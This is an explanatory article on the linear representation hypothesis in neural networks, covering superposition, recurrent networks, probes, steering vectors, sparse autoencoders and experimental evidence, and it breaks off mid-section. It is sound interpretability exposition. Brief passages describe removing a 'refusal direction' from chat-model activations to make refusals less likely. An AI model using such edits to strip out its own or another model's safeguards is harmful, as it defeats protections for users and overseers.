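# The linear representation hypothesis, and when it can be proved for sparse features

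## Activations, directions, sparsity and recurrent networks

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an artificial neural network stores each property of its input, such as the fact that a text is in French, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. The current use of the phrase goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. Many properties seem to correspond to directions inside language models, but some seem not to. Sharma (2025), in *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*, proved the hypothesis for one kind of recurrent network, provided that non-zero inputs are very rare. Understanding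 the proof and the dispute around it takes only a little geometry, nearly all of it two-dimensional.

### One layer in numbers

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a separate weight and adds up the results. This weighted sum is the dot product of the input vector and the neuron's weight vector. For example, if the inputs are 3 and 1, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 computes 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. A second neuron with weights −1 and 2 computes (−1) × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1 from the same inputs.

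A stack of layers that only computed weighted sums would be equivalent to a single layer, so networks also pass each sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, the first neuron outputs 5 and the second outputs 0. A layer's activation vector is the list of its outputs for one input, here (5, 0). This vector is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, which for two neurons is a plane. A layer with thousands of neurons has a space with thousands of dimensions, where lengths, angles and dot products work the same way.

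ReLU preserves multiplication by a positive number but not addition. Doubling the input from (3, 1) to (6, 2) doubles the activation vector from (5, 0) to (10, 0). But ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3, while ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. The proof for recurrent networks depends on this difference between scaling and addition.

A feature is a property of the input that a network may track, and its value measures how strongly the property is present, with zero for absent. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three, the first of which counts every function of the input as a feature and so includes oddities like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude, for example, an unknown chemical structure that a protein-folding model had learned. They settled on the third, properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent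 with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, instead use "feature" for the structure inside the network. It is safer to distinguish the feature, which is a property of the input, from the feature direction, which is the vector that the network adds to its activations when the feature is present, if the hypothesis holds for that feature.

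Take a layer of two neurons and two features. "The text is in French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and "the text is a question" has the direction (0.8, −0.6). (The negative entry means that these are activations before ReLU.) Both vectors have length 1. A text with the value 2 for French and 1 for question produces the activation vector

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

Each neuron's output mixes the two features, so an observer can learn little from either neuron alone. Taking the dot product with each feature's direction separates them. The French direction gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, the value of French, and the question direction gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Both readings are exact because the two directions are at right angles. Their dot product, 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6, is zero, so neither feature affects the other's reading. Every neuron computes a dot product of its inputs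 and weights, so a neuron in the next layer with the weights (0.6, 0.8) receives the French value in a single step. Elhage and colleagues gave this as one reason to expect networks to use directions.

### More features than neurons

If the same two neurons also track whether the text mentions a city, exact readings require the city direction (a, b) to be at right angles to both of the others. For French that means 0.6a + 0.8b = 0, so b = −0.75a. For question it means 0.8a − 0.6b = 0, so b is about 1.33a. Only a = b = 0 satisfies both equations, and a vector of length zero has no direction. In general, a layer of n neurons can have at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another.

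So the third direction has to overlap with at least one of the first two. Suppose it is (1, 0). An English statement that mentions a city then produces the activation vector (1, 0), and the French reading is 0.6 even though the text contains no French. This error is called interference, and it happens when one feature's vector is partly read as another feature. It is caused by superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons by giving them directions that are not all at right angles.

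Neurons that mix features do not by themselves prove superposition. In the first example, both neurons mixed French and question, but there were only two features. Sharma notes that in such cases a change of axes would give each feature its own neuron. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly for this reason.

How much interference costs depends on where the directions point and on how often features coincide. Turn the city direction round to (−1, 0), and put a ReLU after each reading so that negative readings become zero:

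| Features present | Activation vector | French reading | Question reading | City reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Question (1) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| City (1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French (2) and city (1) | (0.2, 1.6) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

With three features stored in two neurons, every reading is correct as long as only one feature is present. When the French and city features are both present, the French reading is too low and the city feature is not detected.

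Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on feature sparsity, meaning how rarely features are active. If each of the three features appears independently in half of all texts, a text that mentions a city also contains at least one of the other two 75% of the time. If each appears in one text in a hundred, this happens about 2% of the time, and the network gets the benefit of a third feature with almost no downside. Assuming independence is optimistic, since French texts tend to mention Paris, but many features are probably both rare and unrelated. Sharma gives the example of academic citations and web requests. Most tokens, the word fragments that language models process, belong to neither, and hardly any belong to both. Researchers call an input k-sparse when at most k features are active in it, so the first three rows of the table are 1-sparse.

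The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so larger layers have room for far more features than neurons. Even in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that represented five sparse features, arranged as a pentagon.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Researchers apply this geometry to real models with three tools. The first, a linear probe, is a linear classifier or regression that they train on labelled examples to read one feature from the activations. Training it amounts to learning a direction for the dot product. If the probe reads the feature accurately, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), probes read two hidden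 variables almost perfectly even from an untrained network with random weights, once the network was about a hundred neurons wide.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers take the average activation vector over prompts the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts it answers. They then add the difference to the activations to make refusals more likely, or remove it to make them less likely.

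A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The set often has several times as many directions as the layer has neurons. Training needs no labels, so the autoencoder can find features that nobody was looking for, but someone then has to work out what each direction represents.

### Recurrent networks

A feed-forward network passes activations from the first layer to the last and keeps nothing for the next input. Processing text and other sequences requires memory, which networks provide in two main ways. A transformer, the design behind most chatbots, keeps a record of every earlier token and can use any of them, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent network processes one item at a time and carries an activation vector of fixed size, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so everything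 it retains from earlier steps must fit in that vector.

In *When Less Memory Helps*, Park and Yang (2026) trained small models on lists of up to 1,024 random key-value pairs, then asked for the value paired with one key. The transformer recalled every value. On lists of 1,024 pairs, the recurrent model, an RWKV-7 with a hidden state of 16,384 numbers, recalled only 7.5% of the values, but it recalled 95% when a cue before the list named the key.

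Recurrent layers have nonetheless returned to large language models, mostly in mixed designs. Qwen3.5 has three of them for every attention layer (the kind that looks back), according to *dQwen3.5* (2026), and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) names Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Granite-4.0-H as further examples. These layers have more elaborate updates than the network for which the proof holds, which Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, define by one line:

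h_t = W_x x_t + W_h ReLU(h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the input at step t and h_t is the hidden state after that step, starting from h_0 = 0. The matrix W_x maps the new input to a vector in the space of the hidden state. ReLU sets the negative entries of the previous hidden state to zero, and the matrix W_h, which is the same at every step, maps the result to another vector. The network adds the two vectors to get h_t and computes the output as a weighted sum of the entries of h_t. Textbooks usually put ReLU around the whole right-hand side. As Sharma explains, that is the same recurrence, except that "hidden state" refers to the numbers after ReLU instead of before it; the network differs from the standard design because it also computes the output from the numbers before ReLU.

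Two neurons are again enough to show the crowding. Let W_x send an input of 1 to (1, 0), and let W_h rotate a vector anticlockwise by a quarter turn and halve it. An input of 2 followed by zeros produces the hidden states (2, 0), (0, 1), (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0). The last is zero because ReLU sets the negative entry to zero. The same input has a different direction when it is new, one step old and two steps old.

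Sharma therefore counts the input at each age as a separate feature. A feed-forward network has a fixed number of features, and a large enough layer could in principle give each one its own dimension. In a recurrent network, the number of features grows with every step while the number of neurons stays the same, so the network must eventually forget or use superposition. Superposition causes interference. For example, if a second input of 2 arrives two steps after the first, the hidden state is (2, 0) + (−0.5, 0) = (1.5, 0), and reading along (1, 0) gives 1.5 instead of 2.

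Rare inputs make such collisions rare, just as rare features do within a single layer. Sharma and colleagues control this temporal sparsity through p, the chance that the input at a given step is non-zero, so a small p means high sparsity.

### What rests on the hypothesis

Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all assume that networks store features as directions, so whether this is true matters well beyond recurrent networks. A linear probe can only read a weighted sum of activations, so a feature stored along a curve may look weak or absent. Steering adds the same vector whatever else the model is representing, which makes sense only if that vector always has the same meaning. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis "the basis for steering vectors". A sparse autoencoder always returns a list of directions, but unless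 the hypothesis holds, there is no reason to think the network itself uses them.

Lee and colleagues found dozens of papers that justify linear methods by taking the hypothesis as a working assumption. They argue that if the hypothesis fails for a particular model, layer and feature, the measurements in those papers remain valid, but the justification for the linear method weakens, and a nonlinear method might have found more.

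## What the hypothesis claims, in its several versions

The idea is older than its present name. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues, who were working with recurrent language models, found that the vectors the models had learned for words allowed a kind of arithmetic: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". Lee and colleagues write the pattern as a shared difference,

emb("queen") ≈ emb("king") + v

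where emb gives a word's vector and v is a "male to female" vector. The same v should lead from "man" to "woman".

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues turned this into a general claim about networks, with two parts. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation vector in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. Linearity means that each feature i has a direction W_i, and that features with the values x_1, x_2 and so on produce the activation vector

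h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …

The two-neuron example with French and question followed this formula. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The step from the text to the feature values can be as complicated as the network allows, and for most interesting features it has to be complicated. Elhage and colleagues add that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and many of the later disagreements start with that choice.

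The phrase then spread faster than any agreed definition. Of the papers that Lee and colleagues counted, 447 appeared in 2025 alone. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) says researchers often use the phrase informally, and offers the formula h = c_1 + … + c_n, with one vector for each concept present. The formula has no feature values, so a concept is either in the sum or not. It therefore describes how features combine but doesn't specify what happens when one of them gets stronger.

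### Scaling and addition

Chris Olah, who helped formulate the 2022 definition, later called it confusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah argued that it conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah now uses "linear representation" only for the second claim, which consists of two properties. Intensity as scaling means a feature twice as strong contributes a vector twice as long in the same direction. Composition as addition means two features present together contribute the sum of their separate vectors.

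The difference matters for features that need more than one dimension. Suppose a layer stores the day of the week as a point on a circle, with each day a seventh of a turn from the last. Each day has its own direction, so no single direction represents "day of the week". The feature still has both properties if a fainter mention of Tuesday shortens the vector without turning it, and the vectors of other features add to it. Olah counts such a feature as linear, while a reader who takes "features are directions" literally would count it as an exception or as seven features.

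Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of scaling or addition would send the field "back to the drawing board". In the same note, he suggests a third criterion, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but leaves open whether it belongs in the definition. This criterion would be hard to meet on the circle of days, because neighbouring days are only about 51 degrees apart, so a reading along Tuesday's ray gives 0.62 for a full-strength Wednesday.

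### All features, or some

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many features they cover. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak version, that networks represent "some or many" of their features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent "all (or the vast majority of)" them that way. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative.

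Some plans for AI safety need the strong version. One proposal is to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe, but a list of directions includes every feature only if the model stores all its features as directions. The proposal also needs a separate claim, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. A network could use a direction for something like the counter in a program's loop, which would fit the strong version but mean nothing to someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it.

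Lee and colleagues restate the strong version as a claim about "all features", so one counterexample would refute it. Smith's own wording allows a few exceptions, and refuting it would require a way to count features, which nobody has.

They mainly object that no observation can refute the weak version, which they think most papers rely on. If someone shows that a model stores the days of the week on a circle, a defender can answer that days of the week were not among the "some" features the hypothesis covers. Confirmations also add up to little. One study of gender looks at pairs such as "king" and "queen", another looks at sentences about nurses, and finding a direction for the first is no evidence of a direction for the second. Results from one model also may not carry over to its successor. Strictly, one solid example is enough to make the weak version true, but that gives no guidance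 about whether the next feature anyone looks at will be linear.

### Word pairs, probes and steering vectors

Victor Veitch, a statistician at the University of Chicago, says in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that he set out to learn whether the hypothesis was true but soon turned to asking what it meant. In the resulting paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) start from pairs that differ in one concept and find three meanings of "linear" in use. In the subspace version, the differences between "man" and "woman" and between "king" and "queen" lie along one line. In the measurement version, a linear probe can detect whether a text is in English or French. In the intervention version, adding one vector to the model's representation of "He is the" changes the predicted next word from "king"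 to "queen".

The last step of a language model connects the three. The final layer turns the context into a vector λ, each word y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y), and the model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore

λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

If all the male-to-female differences are multiples of one vector, the dot product of λ with that vector gives the model's log-odds for female over male words, up to a constant factor. So if the subspace version holds for output words, the shared vector can be used as a probe.

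A steering vector s must meet a further condition. Adding s to λ changes the log-odds by the dot product of s with the word difference. A clean intervention on gender should make that change positive for gender and zero for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as the language of the text. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the second requirement as Pr(z | ℓ + αs) = Pr(z | ℓ), which means that adding any multiple α of the steering vector to the context vector ℓ does not change the probability of another attribute z.

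Probes and steering vectors can then point in different directions. In two dimensions, let the male-to-female difference be (1, 0) and the English-to-French difference be (1, 1). Steering with (1, 0) would raise the log-odds of both female words and French words by 1. The vector (1, −1) raises the log-odds of female words by 1 and leaves those of French words unchanged, so it is the right steering vector for gender, at 45 degrees to the probe (1, 0). By the same reasoning, the steering vector for French is (0, 1).

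Park and colleagues remove the mismatch by replacing the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", which puts independently variable concepts at right angles. This is equivalent to changing the axes in a way that leaves every prediction the same. In the example, the gender probe and the gender steering vector both become (1, 0) in the new axes, and both French vectors become (0, 1).

The argument depends on the model's last step, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, it covers only the final layer, while much of the work on probing and steering uses middle layers. It also needs pairs of counterparts, such as "king" and "queen", and a text about the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious counterpart.

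*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) traces an older version of the hypothesis, related to the subspace version, to Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016. It is stricter in requiring that a subspace, possibly of several dimensions, contain all the information about a concept, with none left elsewhere in the activations.

A successful probe implies much less than a shared difference does. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that, in image models, a linear classifier can separate the values of a concept even if no consistent direction leads from one value to another. For example, suppose English statements are at (0, 0), French statements at (1, 1), English questions at (4, 0) and French questions at (3, 1). The second coordinate separates French from English perfectly, but the step from English to French is (1, 1) for statements and (−1, 1) for questions, and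 these are at right angles.

### Storing a feature and reading it back

The distinction between a feature's place in the activations and the means of reading it has a sharper form in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They split the hypothesis into two conditions. Linear representation is the equation

f = A z

where f is the activation vector for a text, z lists the values of all its features, and each column of the matrix A is one feature's direction. This is the sum from 2022 in matrix form. It is a demanding condition, since it implies that two texts with the same feature values have exactly the same activations. Linear accessibility is the condition that each feature i has a probe vector b_i with

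| b_i · f − z_i | < ε

for every text in a stated set. In words, a weighted sum of the activations gives the feature's value with an error below ε.

Each feature therefore has two vectors, one that the network adds and one that reads the feature. The gender and French vectors above fit this pattern. If gender is stored along (1, −1) with value 3 and French along (0, 1) with value 2, the activation vector is (3, −1). The probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) then read off 3 and 2 exactly, although the two stored directions are not at right angles. A reading is exact only if each probe is at right angles to the other features' stored directions, but the stored directions may overlap. Garg and colleagues use this to explain why the weights that read a feature in a sparse autoencoder often differ from those that write it, and why neither set is more the "true" direction than the other.

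Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a benefit that comes with linear representation. It does not always come with it. Take the earlier directions (0.6, 0.8) for French and (0.8, −0.6) for question, with (1, 0) for city, and assume that at most one feature is present. The activation vector then lies on one of three distinct lines, so a nonlinear rule can identify the feature and its value without error. A linear probe for French has to give 1 on the French direction and 0 on the question direction. In a plane, only (0.6, 0.8) does both, so no linear probe avoids the earlier error of 0.6 for a city. (For larger layers the same gap affects how many neurons a given number of features requires.)

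### A version that can turn out false

Lee and colleagues propose to repair the hypothesis by making it a claim about a specific model M, location l inside the model, feature f and distribution D of inputs.

Whether a feature appears linear can depend on the test data and on how the feature is defined. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen" in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello and found a direction for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, but not for whether it was black or white. Linear probes were right 99% of the time about whose piece it was and only 62 to 75% of the time about its colour.

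Their definition also separates two claims that many papers merge. The first is about the formation of a representation. The feature is linearly represented at l in M over D if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

E_{x∼D} [ loss( W emb(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε

Here emb(x) is the activation vector at l for the input x, y(x) is the feature's true value, and E_{x∼D} is the average over inputs from D. The claim is that a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant predicts the feature with an average loss of at most ε, a tolerance fixed in advance. For example, suppose the feature is "the text is in French", the loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, and ε is 0.05. Then the claim is true exactly when some linear probe reaches at least 95% accuracy on D.

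The other claim is about use, which a probe alone cannot establish. This claim holds if a specified change to the activation vector changes the output as a real change in the feature would have. Researchers can make the change by adding a steering vector, or by a swap, in which they run the model on two inputs and replace the part of the first activation vector that lies in a chosen subspace with the matching part of the second.

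This version can be proved false, as Lee and colleagues wanted, but its first half is easy to satisfy. It tests only linear reading and does not require scaling or addition. It also averages over inputs, whereas Garg and colleagues bound the error on every input. The probes that Kutluozen and colleagues trained on a random, untrained network would pass it for both of the hidden variables they studied. Evidence of formation therefore needs either a comparison with such a network or accompanying evidence of use. This version is also less general, because a result about one model, layer, feature and dataset does not settle whether the claim holds for another combination.

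### When two directions are the same

Even with all of that fixed, "the direction of a feature" can be ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation should include a rule for when two representations count as the same. (A group, in mathematics, is a set of reversible transformations that one can combine.)

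A layer of two ReLU neurons shows why such a rule is needed. If we double the first neuron's incoming weights and any bias, and halve its outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. ReLU preserves multiplication by a positive number, so the neuron's output doubles and the halved weights cancel the change. Suppose that a steering vector and a probe for some feature were both (1, 1) before the change. To keep the same effect, the steering vector must become (2, 1), while the probe must become (0.5, 1) to give the same reading. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8, even though the network's behaviour is unchanged.

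A probe and a steering vector can point the same way for one set of weights but not for another that computes the same function. Linear transformations do preserve scaling and addition, so if doubling a feature doubles its vector in the old axes, it also does so in the new ones. But much of the published evidence consists of angles and lengths, which a linear transformation can change.

The problem can arise within one study. Arditi and colleagues added a refusal vector to the activations of chat models, where the vector's length matters, and in another experiment removed its direction from the activations, an operation that doesn't depend on length. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but argue that the joint conclusion, that one direction governs refusal, is stronger than either supports. They want researchers to state what kind of object they mean, which transformations leave the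 representation unchanged, how they computed the object, and what they claim about it. They grant that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are real, but say that a researcher who relies on this has to show that the angles recur when the network is trained again.

### Which features count

The equation f = A z does not specify which features to use. In the two-neuron example, the activation vector (2, 1) was 2 × French + 1 × question. If each neuron counts as a feature, it is also 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). Any activation vector can be written this way, so the equation excludes nothing without further conditions.

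Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, add the conditions as a postulate. Feature values are never negative, at most K of them are non-zero for any input, and the directions, each of length 1, satisfy

‖A v‖ ≥ γ ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The number 2K appears because two lists with K non-zero entries each can differ in up to 2K places. The inequality then guarantees that different feature lists never produce the same activation vector.

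From this they prove that the set of directions, which they call a dictionary, is unique in the sense that no other dictionary meeting the same kind of conditions describes every input exactly with a lower maximum number of features per input. A dictionary with fewer directions in total needs at least 2K features for some input. They illustrate this with someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a pavement. One word for "tree with pavement" saves space, but when a tree appears alone, the speaker needs a second word to cancel the pavement.

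The theorem requires every combination of K features to occur among the possible inputs, in enough different strengths. With 1,000 features and K = 3, there are about 166 million combinations, many of which presumably make no sense. Features that are only present or absent cannot meet the condition when K is 2 or more, because they do not take enough different values.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that such features exist, and they derive predictions to test. If there is one true dictionary, small sparse autoencoders should find its most common entries and larger ones should keep them. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger sizes. When two autoencoders were trained on different kinds of text,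 26 to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. These results are good evidence that autoencoder features are not mere accidents of size and training data. They are weaker evidence for the postulate, which requires an exact equation for every input, and no evidence either way on whether a network uses the directions.

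### Four tests

The versions of the hypothesis lead to four tests for a feature in a particular network. The scaling test varies the feature's strength and checks whether its contribution to the activations keeps the same direction and grows in proportion to that strength. The addition test presents two features together and compares their combined contribution with the sum of their separate contributions. The linear reading test fits a linear probe and checks whether its error on specified data is within a specified tolerance. The causal use test changes the activations along the feature's vector and checks whether the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed.

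A feature can pass some of these and fail others, as small artificial layers show. Here x, y and z are the values of separate features, none of them negative:

| Activation vector | Scaling | Addition | Exact linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | passes | passes | passes |
| (x, x², y) | fails for x | passes | passes |
| (x, y, min(x, y)) | passes | fails | passes |
| x (0.6, 0.8) + y (0.8, −0.6) + z (1, 0) | passes | passes | fails |

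The failure in the third row is typical of ReLU, which can compute the smaller of two numbers as x − ReLU(x − y). Each feature scales perfectly on its own, and the extra term appears only when both are present. Causal use depends on what comes after the layer. If every outgoing weight from the second neuron in the first row is zero, y passes the other three tests but has no effect on the output.

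## The case that networks store features as directions

The case that networks store features as directions rests on experiments that have found many such directions and on theorems about why ordinary training would produce them. Nearly all the experiments use the linear reading test or the causal use test, and few check scaling or addition. Most of the theorems assume nothing about how rare features are, so if they are right, directions should appear even where features are common.

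### Word analogies

The oldest evidence has held up only in part. GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test, which is impressive because the answer could be any word in the vocabulary. They scored under 30% on the larger test that Gladkova and colleagues built in 2016, though even that is far better than guessing. Most likely, word pairs share a difference vector for some relations but not for others.

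Larger models show the same unevenness. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues found that word pairs differing in gender shared a direction in the last layer of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. The same was true of pairs differing in language, number or word form, and of countries and their capitals, but not of pairs of a whole and its part.

### The Othello model

A small model trained on a board game provides more complete evidence, because researchers know the true state of the board after every move and can test whether the model uses it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list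 of squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% after Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% error of the same probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, small networks with a ReLU layer, got the error down to 1.7%. This looked like a clear case of a network storing a feature as something other than a direction.

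Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes for ownership were right 91 to 99.6% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 62 to 75% for colour. Nonlinear probes for colour reached 98.7%.

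A little algebra explains why colour looked nonlinear. Write ownership as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the turn as +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn, so colour is the product of the two numbers. Suppose the model stores ownership and turn as directions, and a linear probe for colour computes

u × ownership + v × turn + b

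The probe's readings add up to 2b for the two black cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and also for the two white cases, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Black and white therefore have the same average reading whatever weights the probe uses, so no threshold can separate them. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by computing the product of the two values. Ownership is also more useful for the task, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

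Nanda and colleagues next checked whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they added a square's "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations at each layer to flip the disc on that square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 left by Li and colleagues' more elaborate nonlinear edits. Adding an "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Since legal moves depend on many squares, so few errors also suggest that changing one square's vector leaves the others readable, as the addition property requires. The experiment does not test scaling, because a disc's ownership does not come in degrees.

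The weights provide further evidence. When a player uses a square, first-layer attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens) write a vector that points almost opposite to the probe's direction for "this square is empty", with an average cosine of −0.86 over the 60 playable squares. Nanda and colleagues also found heads that attend only to one's own earlier moves or only to the opponent's, which fits a model that tracks ownership. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same probe accuracies, from 90.8 to 99.5%, and success even with a one-layer model.

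The board does not explain everything the model does. Late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model seems to have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares. More generally, if every failed linear probe can be blamed on the wrong choice of feature, no failure counts against the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues concede that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron for the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. Othello is a good case because the new label, besides rescuing the hypothesis, led to predictions about steering and attention that could have failed.

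### Directions in large language models

In the best-known steering result from a large model, Templeton and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing that feature's activation turned the model's output towards the bridge, as Lee and colleagues recount. The same study found directions for security flaws in code, for deception and for sycophancy. Nobody had supplied labels for any of these, so the bridge result counters two doubts about probes, that researchers find only what they train for and that the model may not use what they find. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally represents the bridge, since a strong push along almost any influential direction would change the output in some way.

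Later work has covered more kinds of feature. In a 2025 study of Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA-2 13B, Agarwal and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors for hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues count all six among the examples that support the linear representation hypothesis.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, found directions without training a probe, so their result cannot be an artifact of a flexible one. If a model stores "France" as a direction, the activations for the word "France" should point roughly the same way as those for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". For each attention head in LLaMA3-8B, they compared the activations for each class name with the average activations for indirect descriptions of its own class and of the other classes. The name was closer to its own class in 86% of heads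 for cartoon characters, 90% for emotions, 92% for countries and 98% for animals. But a name can be closer to its own class than to the others even when the vectors for the name and its class are some way from parallel.

### Facts that a model has often seen

Why do some relations have a linear form and others not? Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training text. They studied facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let s be the activation vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and o the last-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The computation between them passes through many nonlinear layers. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single matrix W and constant b could stand in for it, for every musician at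 once:

o ≈ W s + b

To find W, they measured how small changes in s affect o for eight examples of the relation and averaged the results, then rescaled W by a factor chosen for each relation. Their main score, causality, is the share of cases in which using W to edit the subject's vector made the model output another object, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. This is a broader sense of "linear" than a feature direction, because a whole matrix represents the relation.

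Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that the approximation succeeded for more than 80% of countries and their largest cities but for fewer than 30% of stars and their constellations. Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in the training data of GPT-J and two newer OLMo models, whose data is public down to the individual batch. Across 24 relations, the average count correlated with causality at 0.82. The correlation was weaker for counts of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Average causality rose above 0.9, which they treat as nearly perfectly linear, once pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

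Whether the facts appeared early or late in training made little difference. In OLMo checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, relations above the threshold usually had a good linear map, even at the earliest checkpoint. A regression could also use the quality of the linear maps to estimate how often an object appeared in training. Its estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but for subject-object pairs it did little better than guessing the average.

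These are correlations, and models also recall frequent facts best, so it is hard to tell whether frequency produces linear structure directly or through better recall. In OLMo-7B, frequency correlated somewhat more closely with causality (0.82) than with recall accuracy (0.74). In one relation, between foods and countries, causality was higher than recall accuracy at one stage (65% against 42%).

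The exceptions are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. Each star had appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average. Only one other relation, between products and companies, had a similar gap. How the model recalls these facts is unknown. It may use some nonlinear method, or separate linear maps for different groups of stars.

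Counts of individual pairs are probably not the whole explanation either. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the arrangement of related words from patterns in how often words occur together, and finds the predicted arrangement in both word vectors and transformers. The arrangement persists under large changes to the counts, apparently because many other words help determine it. A rare pair might therefore still have a tidy representation because of how its words occur with others.

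### What Park's theorem explains

None of these experiments explains why directions form. Neurons in the next layer can read a direction in a single step, so directions are easy for the network to use, but that doesn't show that training will produce them.

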